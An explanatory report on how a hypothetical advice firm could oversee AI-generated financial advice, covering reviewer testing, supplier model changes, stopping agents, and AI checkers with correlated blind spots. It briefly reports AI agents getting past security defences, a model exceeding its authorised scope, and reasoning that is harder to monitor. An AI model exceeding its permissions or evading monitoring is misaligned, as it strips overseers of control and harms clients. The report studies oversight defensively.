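None of these replies removes the need for evidence. Even if a bank's staff are good at judging ambiguous loans, ABC's reviewers may be poor at spotting missing questions, and only testing them would show it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) drew a similar lesson from the experiment with bankers and recruiters, calling for oversight of the whole arrangement, including the people, instead of relying on individual overseers. Public approval makes less sense for a private firm, but its board could demand the same evidence before a launch.

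### When the software is the better adviser

Firms often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to check it. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 pieces of advice from ABC's model are defective. A reviewer finds and fixes 12 of them, but also replaces 3% of the 980 sound pieces with defective ones, which adds 29. Clients then receive 37 defective pieces of advice, compared with 20 if no one had reviewed them.

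In general, let *p* be the share of the model's advice that is defective, *s* the share of defects the reviewer catches and fixes, and *f* the share of sound advice the reviewer spoils. Review helps only if:

*p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

With *p* at 2% and *s* at 60%, *f* must stay below about 1.2%. If a better model cuts *p* to 0.2%, *f* must stay below about 0.12%, so the same reviewer has to be ten times more careful about overriding. This probably partly explains why human involvement lowered accuracy from 73% to 69% on the fake hotel reviews.

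One answer is for ABC to let reviewers stop a piece of advice and question the client, but not substitute a portfolio of their own. A mistaken stop would then cause a delay and some irritation, which is usually much less harmful than bad advice. If the client's answers show that the model used incorrect facts, it can advise again with the correct ones.

A reviewer who couldn't build a better portfolio can still contribute facts that aren't in the file, or notice that the client asked about something the service doesn't cover. Some checks are also much easier than the work itself. For example, anyone can confirm that a $3,000 debt at 20% costs $600 a year in interest. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives this some support. It found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that dividing the work may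 not have caused the better results.

The reviewer can also look for patterns. If four files in a week contain no question about the client's other debts, that is a reason to suspend the tool, even if the reviewer would have got some of those portfolios wrong. When the model is much more skilled than the reviewer, looking for faults in this way works better than approving advice, because the reviewer doesn't have to produce better advice. It still fails if the reviewer can't recognise the fault. For example, a weaker reviewer may be able to confirm the inputs and arithmetic in a 40-year tax and retirement plan but be unable to judge the strategy.

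### Measuring and improving the reviewers

A firm can estimate what share of defects its reviewers catch by planting some. ABC would write 100 defective files, mix them into the queue without telling reviewers which they are, and make sure none reaches a client. If reviewers catch 70, the detection rate is probably between 61% and 79%. ABC should also count how often reviewers reject sound files, since the formula above uses both rates.

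Human reviewers may miss most bad advice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials of scientific peer review in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors or weaknesses, and training helped little. If ABC's reviewers caught 30% of defects, its 300 clean files would be consistent with about 33,000 defective pieces of advice per million, not 10,000. A second reviewer would help if the two tended to miss different defects. If each independently caught 30%, together they would catch 51%.

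Planting errors tests reviewers only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the papers. Human reviewers may miss different errors, but ABC should certainly plant omissions, such as a conversation in which the model never asks whether the client's income is secure. Regular planting may also keep reviewers alert, because they would no longer go months without finding anything.

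Another remedy is for ABC to show reviewers what the client said and ask for a recommendation and any concerns before revealing the model's advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this kind of exercise reduces over-reliance, and Green considers it promising. It is slow because the reviewer has to do the adviser's whole job, so it suits a sample of files better than every file. The reviewer also still depends on the questions the model asked. If the reviewer and the model disagree, that doesn't show which of them is right, so ABC would need a third person or a call to the client to settle the important disagreements.

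Whether it is better to check many files quickly or a few in depth depends partly on how long each file takes to read. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught 32% of planted defects when it could look up one item, 48% with three and 100% with nine. If a person's results were similar and each lookup took three minutes, nine files could be checked with one lookup each in the time it takes to check one file with nine. If all the files were defective, the quick checks would catch about three defects instead of one. But a person also has to read each file first. If that takes ten minutes, the nine quick checks take 117 minutes, which is long enough for about three full checks, so both methods catch about three defects.

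Full checks then have the advantage, because a reviewer will never find some defects by skimming, no matter how many files they cover. Somebody had to make a phone call to discover that the $7,500 client had casual work and no savings.

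## Can a firm control a system that another company builds and changes?

Finding a fault helps clients only if the firm can act on it. When a reviewer discovered that ABC's original tool ignored emergency savings, ABC suspended the advice, added a rule and contacted its earlier clients. It could do this because it had four powers:

- to set what the system may do;
- to approve changes to it;
- to stop it;
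- to repair the harm it has done.

If ABC rents a language model, the supplier also sets limits on the system, changes it and can switch it off, but ABC alone has to repair any harm the system causes.

### From Company A to a model supplier

In RG 255's outsourcing example, Company A builds the whole advice platform, but the licensee remains responsible for the advice. ASIC expects a firm that outsources to choose its suppliers with due skill and care and monitor their performance for as long as it uses them. ASIC also considers it good practice for the firm to discuss RG 255's requirements with them.

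This works well with Company A, which is building one platform for one customer. The licensee can ask for the decision rules, refuse a change or insist on another test. OpenAI and Anthropic each sell the same models to many businesses, most of them outside financial advice, and decide when to retire them. A small licensee has little chance of negotiating special treatment. Mills expects AI to make firms significantly dependent on suppliers with power over their core operations, though he thinks established firms may have some bargaining power.

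Other companies may also stand between a licensee and the model's developer. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned users of its workflow software that anything they had built on two Claude models would fail after that date. A licensee could be in the same position if it bought its advice tool from a vendor that rented the model from another company.

### Setting what the system may do

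ABC can limit a rented model with written instructions, which the model usually follows. It can also restrict the model with permissions, which other software enforces whatever the model writes.

Suppose ABC uses the model to recommend portfolios and propose orders, but never gives it direct access to client accounts. The model can only send a proposed order to an ordinary program, which checks that the order is for one of the three portfolios, comes from the right client's account and does not exceed the amount the client approved. If the model proposes to put all $7,500 into a mining company, the program rejects the order. ABC can read and test these checks as easily as the five rules in its original tool, even though another company built the model.

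Permissions are much better at controlling actions than advice. The program can reject the mining shares, but it cannot detect that Balanced is wrong for a client whose card debt the model overlooked. Permissions also depend on the security of the software that enforces them, and OpenAI agents got past Hugging Face's defences in July 2026.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for this problem and held the model back. But a licensee has to rely on the supplier's judgement of how reliable a model must be. An agent that handles 20,000 payments a day will overstep twice a day even if it does so in only one of every 10,000.

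Suppliers can also remove settings. ABC might have used a low temperature to make its model's answers vary less. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings the company removed from the 21 October 2026 version of its interface. Its newer models already rejected any value but the default. Anthropic recommends guiding the model with instructions instead, which gives ABC weaker control than the setting did.

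### Approving changes

When ABC rents a model, it can only partly follow ASIC's suggestion to store each version. It can store its instructions, its permission rules and the documents it attaches, but not a closed model, because the supplier keeps the weights. ABC can usually choose a fixed version, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07, and use it until the supplier retires it. If ABC reaches the model through a hosting platform such as DigitalOcean, the platform's own retirement timetable may apply.

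| Company | Usual minimum notice before a model stops working |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days, which it may adjust for OpenAI and Anthropic models |

OpenAI may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with a notice date of 14 October 2026 and a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, three months later. A user on the OpenAI community forum objected that this was "without required notice". There may be a good explanation, such as an earlier warning, but a licensee that had planned for six months would have had to rush.

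Anthropic schedules most of its models to retire no sooner than a year after release. Claude Opus 4.1, whose version date is 5 August 2025, stopped working exactly a year later.

Whether 60 days is long enough depends on how much evidence ABC wants. For a bound of 0.01%, ABC would again need 15,000 hours to review the new model's advice. A reviewer who works 1,600 hours a year has about 263 hours in 60 days, so ABC would need 57 reviewers. With six months' notice, it would need 19. If ABC settled for 300 reviews and a bound of 1%, one person could finish in just over a month.

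Both suppliers tell customers to test the replacement before they switch, and OpenAI recommends running representative requests through both models and comparing the results. It is hard to predict how much an upgrade will change. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar financial advice from GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, but GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. An upgrade could therefore change ABC's portfolios very little but make the reasoning on file less trustworthy.

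Some changes happen unless the customer prevents them. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, an independent tracker, recorded that Microsoft would start automatically upgrading its standard GPT-4o deployments on 9 March 2026, about three weeks before retiring them. A licensee that missed the announcement could have ended up using a different model to advise its clients.

The supplier may also retire what a firm has built around the model. If a licensee has trained its own variant of an OpenAI model, the variant shuts down when the original does. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its tools for storing instructions and running evaluations. A licensee that kept its approved wording or test cases in those tools had to move them or lose part of its records.

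Retiring a model also makes old complaints harder to investigate. A client can sue up to six years after a breach, and by then ABC will probably have used several models. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so ABC can no longer rerun the conversation without the card debt to see whether the advice changes. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown. A licensee could not rely on either, so it should run its important tests and save the results while the model is still available.

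A firm that needs a permanent copy can use an open-weight model. The developer cannot retire or change that copy remotely, but the firm has to host it, secure it and deal with its faults without a supplier's help.

### Two firms that lost control of their own software

Change control can fail even when a firm writes all its own software. Betterment, an American robo-adviser, offers a service called tax-loss harvesting, which sells investments that have fallen in value and replaces them with similar ones, so that clients can use the losses to reduce their tax. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found three kinds of fault in it, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes:

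| Fault | Period | Clients or accounts that lost out | Lost tax benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betterment scanned accounts every second trading day while some of its marketing still promised daily scans | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million |
| It did not disclose limits on the service for clients who combined its own portfolios with outside managers' | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1 million |
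| Two coding errors switched the service off for clients who had chosen it | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million |

Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $9 million penalty, more than twice what its clients had lost.

Betterment deliberately halved the scanning frequency because its trading system had trouble handling the volume of client trades, and nobody analysed how this would affect clients. The average loss was about $76, which a client would hardly notice. The coding errors cost affected clients an average of about $1,600 each, and Betterment learned of the errors only because a client and an outside advisory firm asked questions.

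In July 2017 Betterment adopted a written policy requiring its chief compliance officer, or a delegate, to consider whether software changes called for new disclosures, but inaccurate statements remained for almost two more years. Until April 2021, the firm lacked adequate procedures for its engineers to communicate with the compliance staff who reviewed disclosures. Both groups worked for Betterment, whereas ABC's compliance staff would need to learn about changes from a supplier's engineers.

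Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades using mathematical models, had trouble controlling who could change them. According to the SEC, employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. In 2025 it agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, in a settlement that also covered a breach of the whistleblower protection rule.

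The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that the employee, Jian Wu, secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the SEC, he claimed that the models' forecasts were unique when they effectively copied those of other Two Sigma models, and he obtained millions of dollars in incentive pay. Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges against him.

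At ABC, someone could do similar damage by rewriting a sentence of the model's instructions, which takes a minute and no programming skill. ABC should protect the instructions as carefully as code. A second person should approve each edit, and a program should regularly compare the text in use with the approved text. One advantage of renting a closed model is that nobody at ABC can tamper with its weights.

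### Stopping the system

ABC can cut off a rented model in seconds by cancelling the digital key its software uses to reach the supplier, but deciding when to do so is harder. ABC's original tool either followed its list or did not, whereas a language model may give bad advice in a few cases per thousand even when it is working normally. ABC needs to decide beforehand which failures, and how many, will trigger a suspension. Otherwise its managers will have to decide during a crisis, while worrying about lost revenue.

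The harm from switching off an agent depends on what clients rely on it to do. Someone with $7,500 to invest can wait a week for advice. But suppose ABC's agent pays three bills a month for each of 200,000 clients, or about 20,000 payments a day. If ABC switches off the agent and staff take over at five minutes per payment, they will need about 1,667 hours a day, or 208 people on eight-hour shifts. ABC doesn't have that many spare staff, so clients would miss payments and incur late fees. A manager could reasonably conclude that leaving a faulty agent on would do less harm than turning it off.

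ABC can avoid this choice by having a simpler system ready. For example, while the agent is off, a rule-based program could keep paying regular bills of the usual amount and ask clients about everything else. ASIC already expects continuity, backup and disaster recovery plans for the systems behind digital advice. ABC could also stop the agent in stages, starting with new investments and ending with essential payments.

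The supplier may also stop the system, perhaps at short notice for safety reasons. A second supplier's model is a useful backup only if ABC has already tested it with its own instructions and clients. Mills warns that a failure in a widely used model could spread quickly through firms and markets. Many licensees might then be looking for a replacement on the same day.

Suppliers also face pressure from their users. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT and then restored it, partly because some paying users said they needed more time to switch. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. The version for businesses that build their own software was unaffected at the time.

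Agents also shorten the time available to intervene. When software only gives advice, the client may think about it for a few days, and ABC may find the fault before any money moves. An agent may act within seconds. If 2% of ABC's 20,000 daily payments go wrong, that makes 400 a day. Let *T* be the number of days ABC takes to notice and *H* the number of days it holds each payment before releasing it. As long as *T* is at least *H*, the number of wrong payments that get out is:

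400 × (*T* − *H*)

If ABC notices the fault after three days and holds nothing, 1,200 wrong payments go out. A one-day hold reduces this to 800, and a three-day hold prevents them all. Holding a long-term investment for a day does little harm on average, but a day may be too long to delay an urgent bill. ABC could hold large or unusual payments and release routine ones immediately, though it would then miss wrong payments that look routine.

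### Repairing the harm

Before ABC can compensate clients, it has to find out which of them received bad advice. If the system follows written rules, ABC can often identify those clients from their recorded answers, but a language model's fault may be a tendency, such as treating vague remarks about card debt as if the client had none.

Suppose ABC searches a year's million conversations for phrases about card debt and picks out 8,000 to review. The search could miss a client who wrote about having "a bit on the Visa". To check for missed cases, ABC reviews a random 1,000 of the other 992,000 conversations and finds none. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 0.3% of those 992,000 could still be cases, so the search may have missed nearly 3,000.

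ABC also has to establish when the fault began, which is much easier if every transcript records the model version and the instructions in use. Betterment fell short when it tried to correct its own errors. It determined that one coding error had lasted nearly three years, but told clients only that they might have missed opportunities in 2018. It paid some of them about $28,600 in total for that year and nothing for the earlier period. It wrongly concluded that clients had lost nothing from the error affecting joint trust accounts, and didn't compensate them. It also had no accurate records of which clients had turned on tax-loss harvesting between March 2016 and October 2017.

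Next, ABC has to calculate what clients would have had with sound advice. A client who invested $3,000 instead of paying off the credit card lost about $420 over a year, the difference between the card interest and the likely investment return. This calculation is easy for card debt but not for a retirement plan, because reasonable advisers would have recommended different plans.

ABC has 30 days to report a breach to ASIC, so it will often have to report before it knows how many clients are affected. The supplier may have learned of the fault earlier from other customers' complaints, but ABC will hear about it only if the supplier chooses to tell it or has a duty to.

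Insurance may pay for some of this. ASIC warns that an insurer may treat many clients' losses as a single claim, and the effect of that on the licensee depends on the policy. Suppose ABC pays the first $50,000 of each claim and its insurer pays up to $5 million more, with no yearly limit.

| Fault | ABC pays if it is a single claim | ABC pays if each client is a separate claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 clients lose $420 each ($2.1 million) | $50,000 | $2.1 million |
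| 20 families lose $400,000 each ($8 million) | $3 million | $1 million |

Treating the losses as a single claim helps ABC if there are many small ones, because ABC pays the excess only once. It is worse for ABC if there are a few very large losses, because the insurer's limit also applies only once. Real policies usually have a yearly limit as well. ASIC recommends reviewing the policy at least annually and telling the insurer about material changes to the business. ABC would be wise to ask the insurer whether a new model counts as a material change.

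An agent that trades for clients can create another gap in cover. A firm that manages portfolios for individual retail clients may need a separate authorisation to provide managed discretionary accounts, and ASIC suggests checking whether the firm's insurance excludes these accounts. If ABC added trading to its agent, it might have neither a licence nor insurance that covers the new service.

Clients who lose money in the same way may also sue together. In Money Management's *Could digital advice tools place licensees at risk of class action?*, Nathan Hodge and Amanda Engels of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons say that bad advice from digital tools could lead to class actions. Clients would have to show that a breach of duty caused their loss, which in effect means showing that they relied on the advice. The lawyers knew of only a few class actions seeking damages for breaches of the best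 interests duty, and none involved digital tools.

Hodge and Engels add that a licensee might be able to claim against the tool's developer, depending on the contract and what caused the breach. With a language model, the supplier could blame ABC's instructions and ABC could blame the model. Rerunning the conversation with different instructions might settle the argument, but only if the model still exists.

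### More control than over a human adviser?

Despite all this, a firm may have more control over a rented model than over its own staff. A human adviser can change their approach without telling anyone, while a fixed version of a model stays the same. Permission checks can stop a model from trading outside three portfolios, but a manager may not learn what an adviser recommended until much later. When ABC finds a fault, it can change the model's instructions for every client that afternoon. Retraining 200 advisers would take months, and some would carry on as before.

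Another advantage of software is that it can log each order it tried to place and each refusal, as well as the conversation. Betterment's missing records show that a firm still has to make sure it keeps these logs. Even the notice periods look less alarming when compared with a human adviser, who may resign with a month's notice.

The comparison does not hold when the whole service depends on one model. If one adviser resigns, the others can look after the clients. When the supplier retires the model, it is as if every adviser left on the same day and ABC had 60 days to hire and vet replacements.

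The optimistic case is therefore strongest for a tool that gives narrow advice, runs on a fixed version and has few permissions, because its clients can wait while ABC investigates. It is much weaker for an agent that manages people's bills and investments every day. To find out how dependent it has become on its agent, ABC could switch the agent off for a planned day, with the backup running and staff on hand, and see which payments fail.

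## Can AI be used to supervise AI advice?

A second language model could read every conversation in full, which ABC's human reviewers don't have time to do. It would check each piece of advice against the law and the client's file, and people would examine the advice it flagged. Researchers usually call such a model a judge or a grader, but "checker" describes this job better. Qualified people would still do the sample reviews that ASIC expects.

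### From rubric to calibration

ABC could set up the arrangement like this:

1. Experienced advisers write a rubric, which is a list of specific questions and what counts as a pass. Did the model establish whether the client carries card debt from month to month? Did it ask what the client would live on after losing a job?
2. Ordinary software checks whatever it can check exactly, such as the interest on a debt.
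3. The checker reads the transcript and the file, answers each question in the rubric and quotes the passage behind each answer.
4. ABC holds back any advice that fails a question, or that the checker is unsure about, until a person has decided what to do with it.
5. Qualified people grade a random sample themselves, including advice that the checker passed, without seeing its answers. ABC compares the two sets of grades.

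*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which covers language models in finance, recommends most of this. It adds that firms should keep the checker on a fixed version and document its instructions, and warns that such models "should not be treated as oracles". *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) argues for several specialised checkers, including one that verifies the sums with a calculator and another that checks compliance.

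A busy firm might be tempted to skip step 5, but ABC needs the results to work out its own error rate. Let *p* be the share of advice that is faulty, *s* the share of faults the checker flags and *f* the share of sound advice it flags by mistake. The share of all advice that it flags, *q*, is then *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, which rearranges to:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the checker flags 1.89% of ABC's advice and wrongly flags 1% of the sound advice. If it catches 90% of the faulty advice, then 1% of all the advice is faulty. If it catches only 40%, about 2.3% is faulty. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a more elaborate method that also accounts for these error rates, and notes that most existing set-ups either treat the checker's verdicts as true or correct them only roughly.

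### When the checker shares the adviser's blind spots

If 1% of the million pieces of advice ABC gives each year are faulty, a checker that misses 10% of the 10,000 faulty pieces lets through 1,000, or 0.1% of all advice, provided that people fix everything it flags. ABC might estimate the checker's miss rate by planting faults, as it did to test its human reviewers.

But the checker may catch faults that people plant more easily than faults the adviser model makes. If the adviser took "getting on top of it" to mean that the client had no card debt, a checker trained on similar text may make the same mistake. Suppose shared mistakes like this cause the checker to miss 60% of the adviser's real faults. Then 6,000 faulty pieces of advice get through, or 0.6% of all advice.

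ABC can tell these cases apart only by having people review advice that the checker passed. In a random sample of 3,000 such files, careful reviewers should find about 3 faults in the first case and 18 in the second. In a sample of 300, they might find none or two, and neither result would show which case applies.

### How well do models check advice?

The closest test to ABC's problem comes from Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CompliBench*. They simulated 318 customer service conversations, 122 of them about insurance, and altered some of the rules given to the AI agent so that they knew exactly where it broke the real ones. For each of the agent's turns, the checkers had to identify the rule that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it. These are the results for insurance:

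| Checker | Breaches caught | Conversations with every turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.9% | 28.8% |
| Small model trained for the task | 86.6% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The last column applies a stricter standard than a firm needs, because one wrongly identified rule makes a whole conversation of about 18 turns count as a failure. The researchers also kept only breaches that another model had failed to detect, and newer models would probably do better. But every breach in the test was of a written rule, and advice can be bad in ways that no written rule covers.

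GPT-5 was sometimes too strict with agents that had followed the rules, for example by requiring exact wording, and sometimes too lenient with agents that had broken them. In healthcare conversations, it often missed that the agent had failed to do something, such as ask for a document. This should worry ABC most, because its own worst faults have been failures to ask questions.

The small model's result is encouraging because it caught more insurance breaches than GPT-5, although it had trained on 1,400 airline examples and none from insurance. It was also built on an open model, so a firm could keep an unchanged copy of a checker like this while its supplier kept changing the AI adviser.

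A checker's verdict can also depend on how the evidence is presented. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models detect five kinds of market manipulation in simulated trading. When the researchers removed names that hinted at each trader's role, the models' F1 score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. A conventional detector trained for the task did better with the same evidence. In another experiment, Claude Fable accepted more orders that the rules had rejected when it could read the trader's rationale, though it made this error less often when told to check explicitly. A model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision, so ABC should probably have the checker compare the recommendation with the client's facts before it sees the adviser's explanation.

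Few studies compare AI checkers with human experts, and most are small. In *EADC* (2026), a model's scores on compliance tasks closely tracked a legal expert's, but the comparison covered only 36 responses. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), 15 people, five of them finance professionals, compared pairs of personalised financial advice. Models chose the same answer as the people 78.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%, but this measures shared preferences more than correctness. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) reports high agreement in an audit of financial tasks by three professionals, but the figures measure agreement among the professionals, not between them and the model.

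A strict checker can catch most faults but create a lot of work for human reviewers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded answers to legal questions using the official answers, and agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time. It passed about 3% of the wrong answers but failed 15% of the right ones. At those rates, ABC's checker would let through only about 320 faulty pieces of advice a year, but it would also flag 148,500 sound ones. About one flag in 16 would point to a real fault, and reviewing them all at 30 minutes each would take 49 people. If the checker flagged just 1% of sound advice and caught 90% of faults, six people could handle the work.

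Having the official answer probably helped a lot. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested models on business and finance questions and found that checkers do poorly on questions they can't answer themselves. They agree much better with human graders when given references written by people. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that when models sat a Polish legal exam that included writing a judgment, another model's grades diverged substantially from the human examiners'. Nobody has an official answer for the $7,500 client, but a rubric helps by replacing "Is this good advice?" with questions whose answers are in the transcript.

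### Do different models make different mistakes?

One possible remedy for shared blind spots is to buy the checker from another company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

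Models from the same company shared more of their errors, so it helps to use a checker from a different company than the adviser. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, ABC can expect its adviser to make fewer mistakes, but a checker of similar quality may miss a larger share of those that remain.

The same study, by Kim and colleagues, helps to explain why models seem to rate similar models too highly. When one model marked others, it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too. It underrated stronger models for the same reason. Krumdick and colleagues found that human-written reference answers reduced this self-preference.

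Adding more checkers helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that *k* checkers are worth is roughly:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r*, the average correlation between the models' errors, was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters as accurate as these models would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of those errors were on sentences that people also read differently, but panels of people were more independent, worth 4.0 to 5.8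 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other models were worth 3.5 votes, and that varying the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors.

Suppose ABC uses two checkers that each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of faults, and 100 of the 10,000 get through. If their misses have a correlation of 0.391, both miss about 4.5%, and about 450 get through. The second checker is still worth having, but ABC would be wrong to report the figure of 100 to its board if the misses are correlated.

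Sending advice to a person whenever the checkers disagree has the same weakness, because they don't disagree about a fault they all miss. Kohli describes an alternative, Trust-or-Escalate, which uses a single model's confidence to decide what people should see, but it would also let through a mistake the model made with confidence. Mills expects firms to use AI in all three "lines of defence": serving customers, monitoring compliance and internal audit. If all three use one supplier's model, they could all miss the same fault. Checks that use a calculator, a written rule or a phone call to the client are less likely to miss it.

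### When the adviser is more capable than the checker

Scalable oversight is the study of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while they worked on difficult questions. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

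How well AI can supervise AI depends partly on how much more capable the supervised system is. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. In one of its set-ups, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker model decides which is right. The paper estimates that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time with a 400-point gap, and less often with a larger one. Judges with more general ability did better, while the debaters' ability made little difference, which suggests that using a weak checker to save money is unwise. However, the questions debated had known answers, unlike those in a 40-year retirement plan.

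The amount of human work a checker can save is also limited. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the checker is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the number of human judgements needed by more than half. If that carried over to the 30,000 reviews ABC needed for a tight bound on its error rate, people would still have to do at least 15,000. The saving could be larger on narrow questions where a checker can be more accurate than the adviser, such as whether anyone asked about debt.

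### The regulator's own AI

Mills recommends that the FCA build an "agentic supervisory model", in which the regulator uses AI to monitor many firms. Supervisors now mostly deal with one firm at a time and rely on periodic reports. Under the proposal, AI agents would sort firms' submissions, check the evidence against the regulator's expectations, draft requests for information and log unresolved issues. Other tools would track complaints, prices and customer outcomes across firms in near real time.

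Pooling complaints across firms could reveal faults that no single firm can see. Suppose 50 firms rent the same model and each normally gets about 20 complaints a month. After an update, each gets 23. No firm would notice, because random variation alone often moves the number by four or five. But the total across all 50 firms would rise from 1,000 to 1,150, and chance normally moves that total by only about 30. The regulator could then ask the firms what had changed. The regulator wouldn't need to be better than the model at financial advice, but it would depend on clients realising that something was wrong and complaining.

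Mills would limit the FCA's AI to his Consultant and Approver levels, so that it could recommend and prepare actions but human supervisors would make the key decisions. Firms would have to supply more structured and timely data, and he suggests simpler systems or longer transitions for small firms. He warns that the regulator must set its thresholds carefully, because closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking. The FCA's board had not yet decided which of his recommendations to adopt when PwC's *FCA-commissioned review sets seven-point AI agenda for retail finance* (2026) appeared in July.

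### Do people keep control, or does the problem move up a level?

Mills defines meaningful human control as people having real understanding of AI systems, authority over them and the ability to intervene, so that they can challenge and override the output and remain accountable for the results. On an optimistic view, a firm with a good checker meets this definition better than one without, because people write the rubric, choose what triggers a review, decide the flagged cases and can suspend the service. The rubric also gives staff a list they can read, argue about and change, which ABC lost when it gave up its five rules. Managers have always supervised more work than they could read by relying on others to tell them what needs attention.

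On a pessimistic view, ABC now has two systems it can't fully explain. Nobody can interpret the checker's weights, its supplier may retire it, and its error rate has to be measured again after each update. A third model that checks the second would have the same problems. If the checker flags few cases for human reviewers one week, that could mean either that the advice was good or that the checker had stopped detecting a problem.

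Both answers can be right about different parts of the same service. A person can confirm from the transcript in a minute or two whether the model asked about card debt, so people can test the checker on that question as often as they like. They stay in control there, and the chain of models ends with someone who can tell whether the last one is right. But if the firm's own experts can't judge whether a retirement strategy is the best one for a client, they can't test a checker on that question either, and their approval would mean only that two models agreed.

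## Do regulators think the existing duties are enough?

Regulators in Australia and the UK say the duties they already enforce are enough, and neither country has written new conduct rules for AI advice. Under those duties, someone at ABC is accountable for a 40-year retirement strategy even if nobody there can judge it. The regulators are less satisfied with the firms, some of which started using AI before deciding who would oversee it.

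### Australia: the 2016 guide still stands

ASIC still treats the law as technology-neutral, so a licensee that replaces five written rules with a language model owes its clients the same duties as before. That position is easy to defend for the statute, because a duty to act in the client's best interests doesn't go out of date when the software changes. ASIC's guidance in RG 255 is more dated, because its expectations refer to things like decision rules and have hardly changed in ten years.

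ASIC's Report 798, published in October 2024, examined how 23 licensees in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice governed their use of AI. The licensees reported a total of 624 uses, and nearly half of the licensees had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. ASIC warned that firms were adopting AI faster than they were learning to govern it, but it did not blame the law. The data came from December 2023, before today's models, so the report is now mostly useful as a record of ASIC's reasoning.

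In 2026 both of the main financial regulators wrote to the industry, about a week apart. Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's commentary, discusses the letters. APRA, the prudential regulator, wrote on 30 April, after questioning larger banks, insurers and superannuation trustees in late 2025. It had seen that some firms' checks were not keeping up with the scale, speed and complexity of their AI, and that there was "overreliance on vendor presentations and summaries".

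APRA expects boards to know enough about AI to challenge how management uses it. It also wants institutions to involve people in high-risk decisions, have workable fallbacks for critical operations and actively manage their dependence on suppliers. Much of this resembles what ASIC asked of digital advisers in 2016. But APRA's expectations apply to the institutions it supervises, which do not include a small stand-alone advice firm like ABC.

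ASIC's letter of 8 May to every licensee was about cyber attacks. ASIC urged firms not to "wait for perfect clarity" before strengthening their defences against attackers who use the newest models, and told them to put the letter before their boards. ABC could use the letter to protect its advice tool from intruders, but would get little help from it in deciding whether its staff understand why the tool recommends Balanced.

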